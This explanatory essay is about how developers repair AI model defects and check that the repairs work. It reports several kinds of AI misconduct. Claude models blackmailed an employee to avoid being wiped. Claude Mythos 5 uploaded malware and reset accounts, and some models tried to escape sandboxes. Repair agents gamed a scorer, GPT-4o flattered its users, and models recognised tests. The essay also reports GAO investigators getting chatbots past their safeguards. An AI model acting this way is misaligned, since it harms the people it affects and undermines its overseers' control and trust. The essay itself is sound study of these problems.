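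More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI update how ChatGPT responds in mental health conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules in tests rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence on the chatbot.

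In these results, failures fell by about 89%, 61% and 94%. The 61% drop, for suicide, is below OpenAI's range of 65–80%, so the company probably measured the two sets of results on different conversations. After the update, 9% of the test answers about suicide still broke the rules.

Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39–52% fewer problems with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. This is a weaker test of the repair because GPT-5 may already have done better than GPT-4o, an older model, before the update. The results are good evidence that the model's behaviour improved, but OpenAI defined the desired behaviour and published the results itself.

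### Removing blackmail from Claude's behaviour in tests

Anthropic has described one of its repairs in more detail, including the attempts that didn't work. The defect appeared in a fictional scenario where a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee plans to wipe the model and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, but no Claude model has done so in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5.

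In the longer technical report, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might never have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

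The researchers concluded that the third explanation was largely correct. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat, whereas the model in the scenario was using tools and acting on its own. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which would have been unlikely if the rewards had caused it.

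The team tried the obvious fix of training on similar scenarios, using about 10,000 examples (roughly 30 million tokens) in which the model had resisted temptation. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

The examples in the first attempt had shown the right action but seldom explained why it was right. The team then changed how the examples explained the decision. The system prompt told the model to think carefully about rules, honesty and its own uncertainty while it wrote its answers. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without them. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the team used 85 million tokens.

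A much smaller set of examples, three million tokens in total, worked equally well, although the examples looked nothing like the test. In each one, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's behaviour specification for the model. When the team skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

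Training a model on scenarios very close to the test could also hide the defect. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, the model almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, on these scenarios. The perfect scores of later models are better evidence of a general repair, though Anthropic published the test scenario in 2025 and newer models may have seen descriptions of it during training.

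The strongest evidence comes from another experiment, in which the training material had nothing to do with blackmail. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. A repair needs to last because developers keep training their models for other purposes and can undo it by accident.

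Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods prevent reward hacking, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tested. Two months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Claude agents that repair other models

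Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do most of this work. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to repair a small open-weight model. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, wrote the code, trained the model and shared their findings on a forum. A separate program scored the results.

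The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 60% to 90% has closed 0.75 of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

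According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents proposed few new methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published research.

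Five agents cost roughly $960 over 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of the chips. Chen and colleagues pay their human researchers $150 an hour. They asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the humans submitted an idea without seeing any results. Anthropic's summary highlights that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. Claude's best method beat the best human one by only 20%.

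The most relevant experiment for AI developers used a weaker model to repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 was used to repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

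Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The paper more modestly says that published procedures for other models use roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Neither figure means that 2,400 examples could replace the full procedure, which covers many more problems than these ten. Sonnet 5 also selected its data using the same audit that produced the 65% score, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

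The method requires a good measure of the defect, which new or very rare defects lack. Chen and colleagues also warn that the repairs may have damaged abilities they didn't test, and that later reinforcement learning on other tasks might undo the gains. The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

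If these results hold for larger models, the training steps of a repair will become much cheaper. Paying experts to define the defect and design a way to measure it will then make up a larger share of the cost, and developers will have less reason to leave a well-measured defect unrepaired.

### Claude Mythos 5 and its successors

The defects in Claude Mythos 5 were harder to explain. In a hacking exercise mistakenly connected to the internet, the model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. In an assessment updated on 10 September 2026, Anthropic identified two faults in the model. It showed biased reasoning by dismissing strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was reckless, meaning it was willing to cause harm to finish a task.

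Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, its published reports on its models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. The company knew of these tendencies but had underestimated how serious they could become.

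The researchers could not find a single root cause. They searched the reinforcement learning records for mildly biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut obeyed the letter of the rules. A classifier flagged such reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% towards the end. Because the rate fell, the rewards probably did not strongly encourage the habit.

Some of Mythos 5's training environments looked suspicious. In some tasks with simulated websites, a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or reset other people's accounts instead, and justified this by saying that the site wasn't real. This happened in only about 0.025% of its training episodes. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments.

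The clearest evidence concerns training that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5. The company made two versions of the model, one trained in a few environments that taught it to respect boundaries. Anthropic worried that these environments made the model lazy, and it had little evidence that they helped. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake.

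That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the environments, because the released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions. Anthropic therefore took a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of alignment environments. A model graded biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment training. This experiment shows that extra training could have reduced the defect, even though its exact cause is unknown.

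Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary use.

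The improvement looks less impressive when compared with older models. Claude Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 22%, both below the rates for the newest models, so on this test the successors mostly corrected an unusually bad model. They made more progress on another test, which measured attempts to break out of a restricted computing environment. The rate was 56% for Opus 4.6 and 59% for Mythos 5, but 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

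Anthropic believes better environments and more alignment training explain the lower rates, but it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the newer models. Those models' training differed from Mythos 5's in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. The improvement is only in the newer models' weights, so any copy of Mythos 5 still in use has the defect.

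## Showing that a repair worked

To show that a repair worked, a developer has to answer four questions, each with its own test. The table applies them to the hypothetical household assistant that told people to take two pills after missing one.

| Question | How the company could check |
|---|---|
| Is the reported case fixed? | Ask the nurse's question again, many times |
| Are close variants fixed? | Ask about other medicines, in Portuguese, with spelling mistakes, and late in a long conversation |
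| What became worse? | Ask harmless questions about medicines and repeat the tests for older defects |
| Does the fix hold in real use? | Count bad answers in real conversations after the release, and again after each later update |

A good result on one test implies little about the others. In the backdoor example above, the company that trained its model to refuse the jaguar question had fixed the reported case and almost nothing else. An assistant that refused to discuss medicines at all would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

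### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the team asks the nurse's question 20 times and gets 20 good answers. If the old model gave the bad answer one time in ten, it would have produced 20 good answers about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The team needs roughly 30 good answers in a row before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a model fails at rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

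(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

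Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is high for a popular chatbot. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, it would mean 120,000 failures. To show that there are fewer than 100 failures a week, a tester would need about 36 million trials without a failure.

Showing that a repair failed takes far less work than showing that it worked. Reuters needed fewer than 100 requests to find that Grok was still making the images xAI had promised to prevent.

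The tester also has to allow for mistakes in grading the answers. If a grader catches only 80% of the failures, the tester needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. If the grader also wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms over 30,000 good answers, and a person has to check each one.

### Why test prompts differ from real use

The rule depends on the test prompts being a random sample of the conversations the model will have, which they rarely are. Pharmacists tend to write clear, complete test questions. Real users misspell drug names, attach photographs, and mention a missed pill forty messages into a conversation about something else.

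Suppose 2% of the questions about missed doses are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, and the assistant gets one in 200 of the Portuguese questions wrong but every English one right. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who tries only English questions will see no failures, whether they try 30,000 or 300,000. Repeating prompts has a similar drawback. Asking 300 questions 100 times each gives a precise failure rate for those 300 questions but a poor estimate for all the others.

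A company can test the repaired model on recorded conversations, if its privacy rules let it keep them. But these records contain the old model's replies. The repaired model would have replied differently, and the user would then have written something else.

When people exploit a defect, its average rate in ordinary conversations matters less than how long a determined person needs to trigger it. A repair might cut an attacker's chance of success from 7% to 1% per attempt. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

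A model can also spoil a test by recognising it. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or a temptation that appears too conveniently, and a model may behave better when it notices them. If it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will be measured as 1 in 10,000. Running more of the same tests won't correct this error.

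Recognizing a test may also make a model look worse than it is. The newer Claude models in Anthropic's hacking simulation had correctly concluded that it was a simulation before they did serious harm, so they might have been more careful on a real network. This is only partly reassuring, given Mythos 5's earlier mistake about whether its network was real.

A staged release avoids many of these problems because the prompts come from real users. The model in the earlier example gives a dangerous answer once in 50,000 conversations and handles five million a day. If the company sends 1% of those conversations to a repaired version, the old failure rate would produce about one dangerous answer a day in that group. Three days without one would be fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen, provided the company can spot every dangerous answer. The users in the trial bear the risk if the repair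 has failed, so this is a poor way to test a fix for a defect that could kill someone.

### PatchBench

Developers can test a repair on close variants of the original failure and check for side effects before releasing it to users. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure both for repairs against jailbreaks.

Engineers have nothing to repair when a model already refuses a prompt, so the researchers looked for prompts on which each model had failed. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, discarded duplicates and weak or malformed prompts, and sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, a safety classifier, identified 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model then compared these failures in pairs and chose the more harmful one. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the rating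 system used in chess. They read the 200 top-rated failures for each model and kept 50, or 400 in total.

Of the 309 different prompts in the final collection, 241 were chosen for only one model. A developer that tests its model with a competitor's prompts may therefore miss that model's worst failures, although a prompt might still make a model fail even if it isn't among the 50 chosen for that model.

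For each failure, a language model writes 29 neighbouring prompts:

- **Harmful variants (19).** These comprise ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar.
- **Harmless prompts with the same structure (5).** For the pill question, one might be "I forgot to water my fern yesterday, should I give it twice as much today?"
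- **Harmless prompts with the same key words (5).** An example would be "Why do leaflets warn against taking a double dose?"

The correction score is the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses. The preservation score is the share of the ten harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse.

Canesse and colleagues used these scores to test four versions of activation steering, which changes the numbers passed between a model's layers as it produces an answer but leaves the weights unchanged. Here the changes were meant to push the model towards refusing. The simplest version, AST, applies the push on every prompt. CAST applies it only when it detects a certain internal pattern, while AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary its strength. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

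The table shows the results for Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |

AdaSteer and AST would look equally good on a test that used only harmful prompts, but AST made the model refuse more than 70% of the harmless prompts. The exam scores would have shown some of the damage from AST, but not the damage from CAST. CAST lowered Gemma's exam score by half a point and its preservation score by 22 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the exam score fell by 0.07 points and the preservation score by 26.3.

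The reasons for the wrongful refusals also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama seldom refused harmless questions because they contained alarming words, but it often refused those that had the same form as the harmful one. Testers who check only for alarming words would miss these refusals.

Without steering, the four models tested most closely already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts in each group, even though they had complied with the original prompts. A developer that runs the variants only after a repair would credit the repair with those refusals.

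WildGuard scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority view of three human graders on 92.6% of a sample of 202. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly reported them, so harmless requests were probably refused slightly more often than the scores show. Because the scores count only refusals, a vague, useless reply to a harmless question also counts as a success.

None of the four methods changes the weights, so the results do not show how much damage retraining would do. A team could measure that damage using the same kinds of neighbours. Canesse and colleagues also leave open how to measure the damage when a developer repairs many failures at once and the wrongful refusals accumulate.

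### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

Prompts written to a template can't reproduce what a persistent person does after a refusal. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out inquiries for the US Congress, persisted after refusals without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes the results.

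The investigators chose Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used chatbots. They randomly assigned two to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four responded with safeguards such as refusals, deleted information or account suspensions, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. Each chatbot supplied detailed information, including specific targets and methods, in less than 12 hours. GAO checked what it safely could through research, site visits and interviews with experts. It does not identify which chatbot produced which plan, and it withholds the prompts.

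GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic objected that the investigators had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but considered it outside its inquiry. The tests are therefore much better evidence that people can defeat the safeguards than that chatbots make attacks easier to plan.

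GAO also acknowledged, as MeriTalk reported, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the chatbots. Four successes in four attempts cannot give a precise failure rate, but they show that a patient user could get past the safeguards.

All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests, and OpenAI offered some evidence. It replayed the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its own policies. Astra refused the prompts behind all three, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and GAO did not verify it in its report.

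The replay is reasonable evidence that OpenAI has fixed the reported cases, but weak evidence about anything broader. Three refusals in three trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, by the exact version of the formula above. The other 322 requests add little, because OpenAI thought the old model had already handled them acceptably. The replay also repeats only requests that suited the old model, whereas a person refused by Astra would change their approach, as the GAO investigators did when ChatGPT refused.

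The company's count of three bad responses raises another difficulty, because a grader who judges each answer separately can miss a plan that someone pieces together from many acceptable answers. Kevin Walsh of GAO described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. Its representatives had classed a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer, but the investigators still got the information they wanted.

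OpenAI disputes how much of the plan came from ChatGPT, with some justification, since the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO responded that ChatGPT ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the prompts.

A better test of the repair would give new investigators the same 12 hours with the newer model and let them adapt. GAO cannot require such a test. Its report makes no recommendations because, as Walsh explained, it examines private companies' products rather than a government agency's work.

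### How a regulator checks software repairs in cars

Carmakers in the United States face a more formal check. A carmaker that recalls vehicles for a safety defect must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing the defect, the vehicles and the remedy. If the problem seems to continue, the agency can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. A query does not mean the remedy failed, but it can lead to a new or wider recall. NHTSA has opened queries into software repairs by Tesla and Waymo.

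On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but needs an attentive driver. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. According to Teslarati, the update added checks on drivers who used Autosteer, the steering function, away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. It also suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention.

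NHTSA opened its query in April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes in cars with the update. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also raised the concern that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released further updates that appeared to address the same problems, and the agency wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

Twenty crashes in about four months cannot show whether the update helped, because the count doesn't account for how far people drove or how many similar crashes occurred before. NHTSA's direct test is more informative. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the camera obscured, the agency could not find any difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began.

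By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the remedy worked. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed the query.

**Waymo and school buses.** Waymo's driverless taxis began passing stopped school buses after a routine software release in August 2025. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The software already had the instruction to avoid blocking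 such vehicles, but it had not caused this behaviour before the release.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected vehicle to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The filing listed 12 traffic citations, all from before the update was complete, and no collisions.

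Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to. The school district in Austin, Texas, was less confident, having recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo promised that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reported that the count had reached 24 by mid-January.

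One of the January cases had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin on 12 January. The software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update may have corrected the fault that Waymo described, since this car stopped and waited, but the children at the bus stop faced the same danger.

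NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents occurred after the date of the remedy. That could be true whether the update helped a lot or not at all. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between then and the query, so at a constant rate about 85% of the incidents would have come after the update. School holidays and changes in the distance driven also complicate the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a small news site's summary of the filing, notes that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

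Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to notice the violation and issue a ticket. Waymo's first known case did not lead to a citation. NHTSA's query remains open, and the agency intends to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

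## Why an order from the top may not change the weights

A general order to make an AI system safer in some respect may come from a company's leadership, its published rules or a law. The weights change only when engineers train or edit the model, and for that they need specific examples or scores. Several groups of employees therefore have to turn the order into these before it affects the model, and the work can stop with any of them even if nobody refuses to do it.

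### The steps between an order and a released model

Suppose the head of the company that makes the household assistant orders staff to stop it from agreeing with users who are wrong about their medicines. The table shows what the staff would have to produce and how the order could fail at each step.

| Step | What the staff produce | How the order can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | An announcement that the assistant must correct mistaken users | Everyone agrees, but nobody has the job of doing it |
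| Written behaviour | A rule that the assistant must object when a user plans to change a dose without advice | The rule asks for honesty and support without ranking them |
| Measurable test | 500 conversations with mistaken users, and instructions for grading the replies | The team tests only the assistant's knowledge of medicines, which is good |
| Training data or reward signal | Example replies, or a score that penalises agreement with a mistake | Another score rewards replies that users like |
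| Training run | A new set of weights | The run waits for staff or computing power, or other changes in the same run cancel the effect |
| Release | The new model in the product | Managers choose a different version because users prefer it |

Anthropic's repairs, described above, include failures at two of these steps. The safety training for the Claude 4 models did not cover the situations where the blackmail occurred, and Anthropic chose not to release the version of Claude Mythos 5 that it had trained to respect boundaries.

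Leaders may not notice that their order did not change the weights. If an engineer adds a line to the system prompt instead, the assistant will correct a mistaken user in a demonstration for the chief executive, much as it would after successful retraining. The difference appears only when someone uses the model without that prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in some detail how this happened. The programmer Simon Willison, who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). But outsiders can't check OpenAI's account against the training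 records.

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. They first fine-tune the model on good answers, then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals that score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The Model Spec's rule against flattery could therefore influence the model's weights, but how much depended on the other signals and how heavily each one counted.

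The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

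The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual reviews.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which compares versions on real users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | The small group of users seemed to like it |
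| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. But new versions did not have to pass a test for any of these problems. The expert testers did not name sycophancy. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style, which may have been the same problem described differently.

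The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this defect. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had also used such ratings as a reward, which helped cause the problem. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would score well on those ratings, so the good result was weak evidence against the testers' doubts.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

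The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early reactions. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Free users got the older model first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), and paying users followed on Tuesday.

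OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that OpenAI could not simply switch the behaviour off with a prompt, because fine-tuning had put it in the weights. OpenAI said that editing the prompt relieved much of the problem, but gave no measurements. It still replaced the weights with an earlier set.

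### How a second reward can outweigh the first

A new reward signal can reverse what a model learns, even if nobody changes the old one. In an invented example, a user tells a household assistant, "I feel fine now, so I've halved my blood-pressure tablets." A candid answer explains that the tablets may be why the user feels fine and advises them to call their doctor, while a flattering answer praises the user for listening to their body.

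The company scores both answers in two ways. Its main signal follows the behaviour specification, and the other predicts whether users would press thumbs-up.

| Signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User feedback | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If feedback has weight w, the main signal has the remaining weight, 1 − w. The total scores are

candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

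flattering = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two totals are equal when 0.3 = 0.8w, so w = 0.375.

| Weight of user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.72** | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | **0.68** | 0.62 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | **0.70** |

Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. Training makes the assistant more candid when feedback is weighted at 0.2, but more flattering when it is weighted at 0.5. At both weights, the main signal scores the candid answer 0.3 higher than the flattering one, so an engineer who inspects only that signal will find nothing wrong with it.

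The example also shows why testing each change separately can miss a problem that the changes cause together. Suppose three teams each propose raising the weight on feedback by 0.1, starting from 0.2. With any one change, the weight is 0.3 and the candid answer still wins. With all three, it is 0.5 and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and its changes were of different kinds, so these numbers illustrate its explanation without confirming it.

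Average scores could rise while the assistant's answers to mistaken patients get worse. Users tend to like the correct answer to a question such as how to remove a wine stain, so their feedback is a useful signal on such questions. If most test questions are of this kind, the assistant will appear to improve overall.

The company could give feedback less weight, but would lose some of the benefit of feedback on ordinary questions. It could instead deduct points for endorsing a mistake. At a feedback weight of 0.5, any deduction above 0.10 would make the candid answer score higher. Applying the deduction during training requires a grader that reliably recognises when the assistant endorses a mistake. This is much the same tool as the missing test, so a developer that hasn't learned to measure a defect will usually struggle to train against it.

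### OpenAI's promises and GPT-4o's later history

In the week of the rollback, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its first promises were to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let more people test models before release. It also planned to offer a choice of default personalities, since one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

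The fuller account, published on 2 May, dealt more directly with the decision to launch. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. Volunteers would try some updates first in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

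The promise to block releases mattered most, because a test has little effect if managers can overrule a bad result whenever users like the model. But OpenAI did not publish a threshold for blocking a launch, so if testers were uneasy about a model that users liked, someone would still have to judge whether to release it.

The order against sycophancy eventually reached the training of a new model, GPT-5. In the GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, a step that had been missing in April. By OpenAI's own preliminary measurements, sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This training did not change the weights of GPT-4o itself.

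OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had become attached to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes it as known for its people-pleasing style. The restored model did not include the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. But customers wanted the older model back partly for its warmth, after OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter less.

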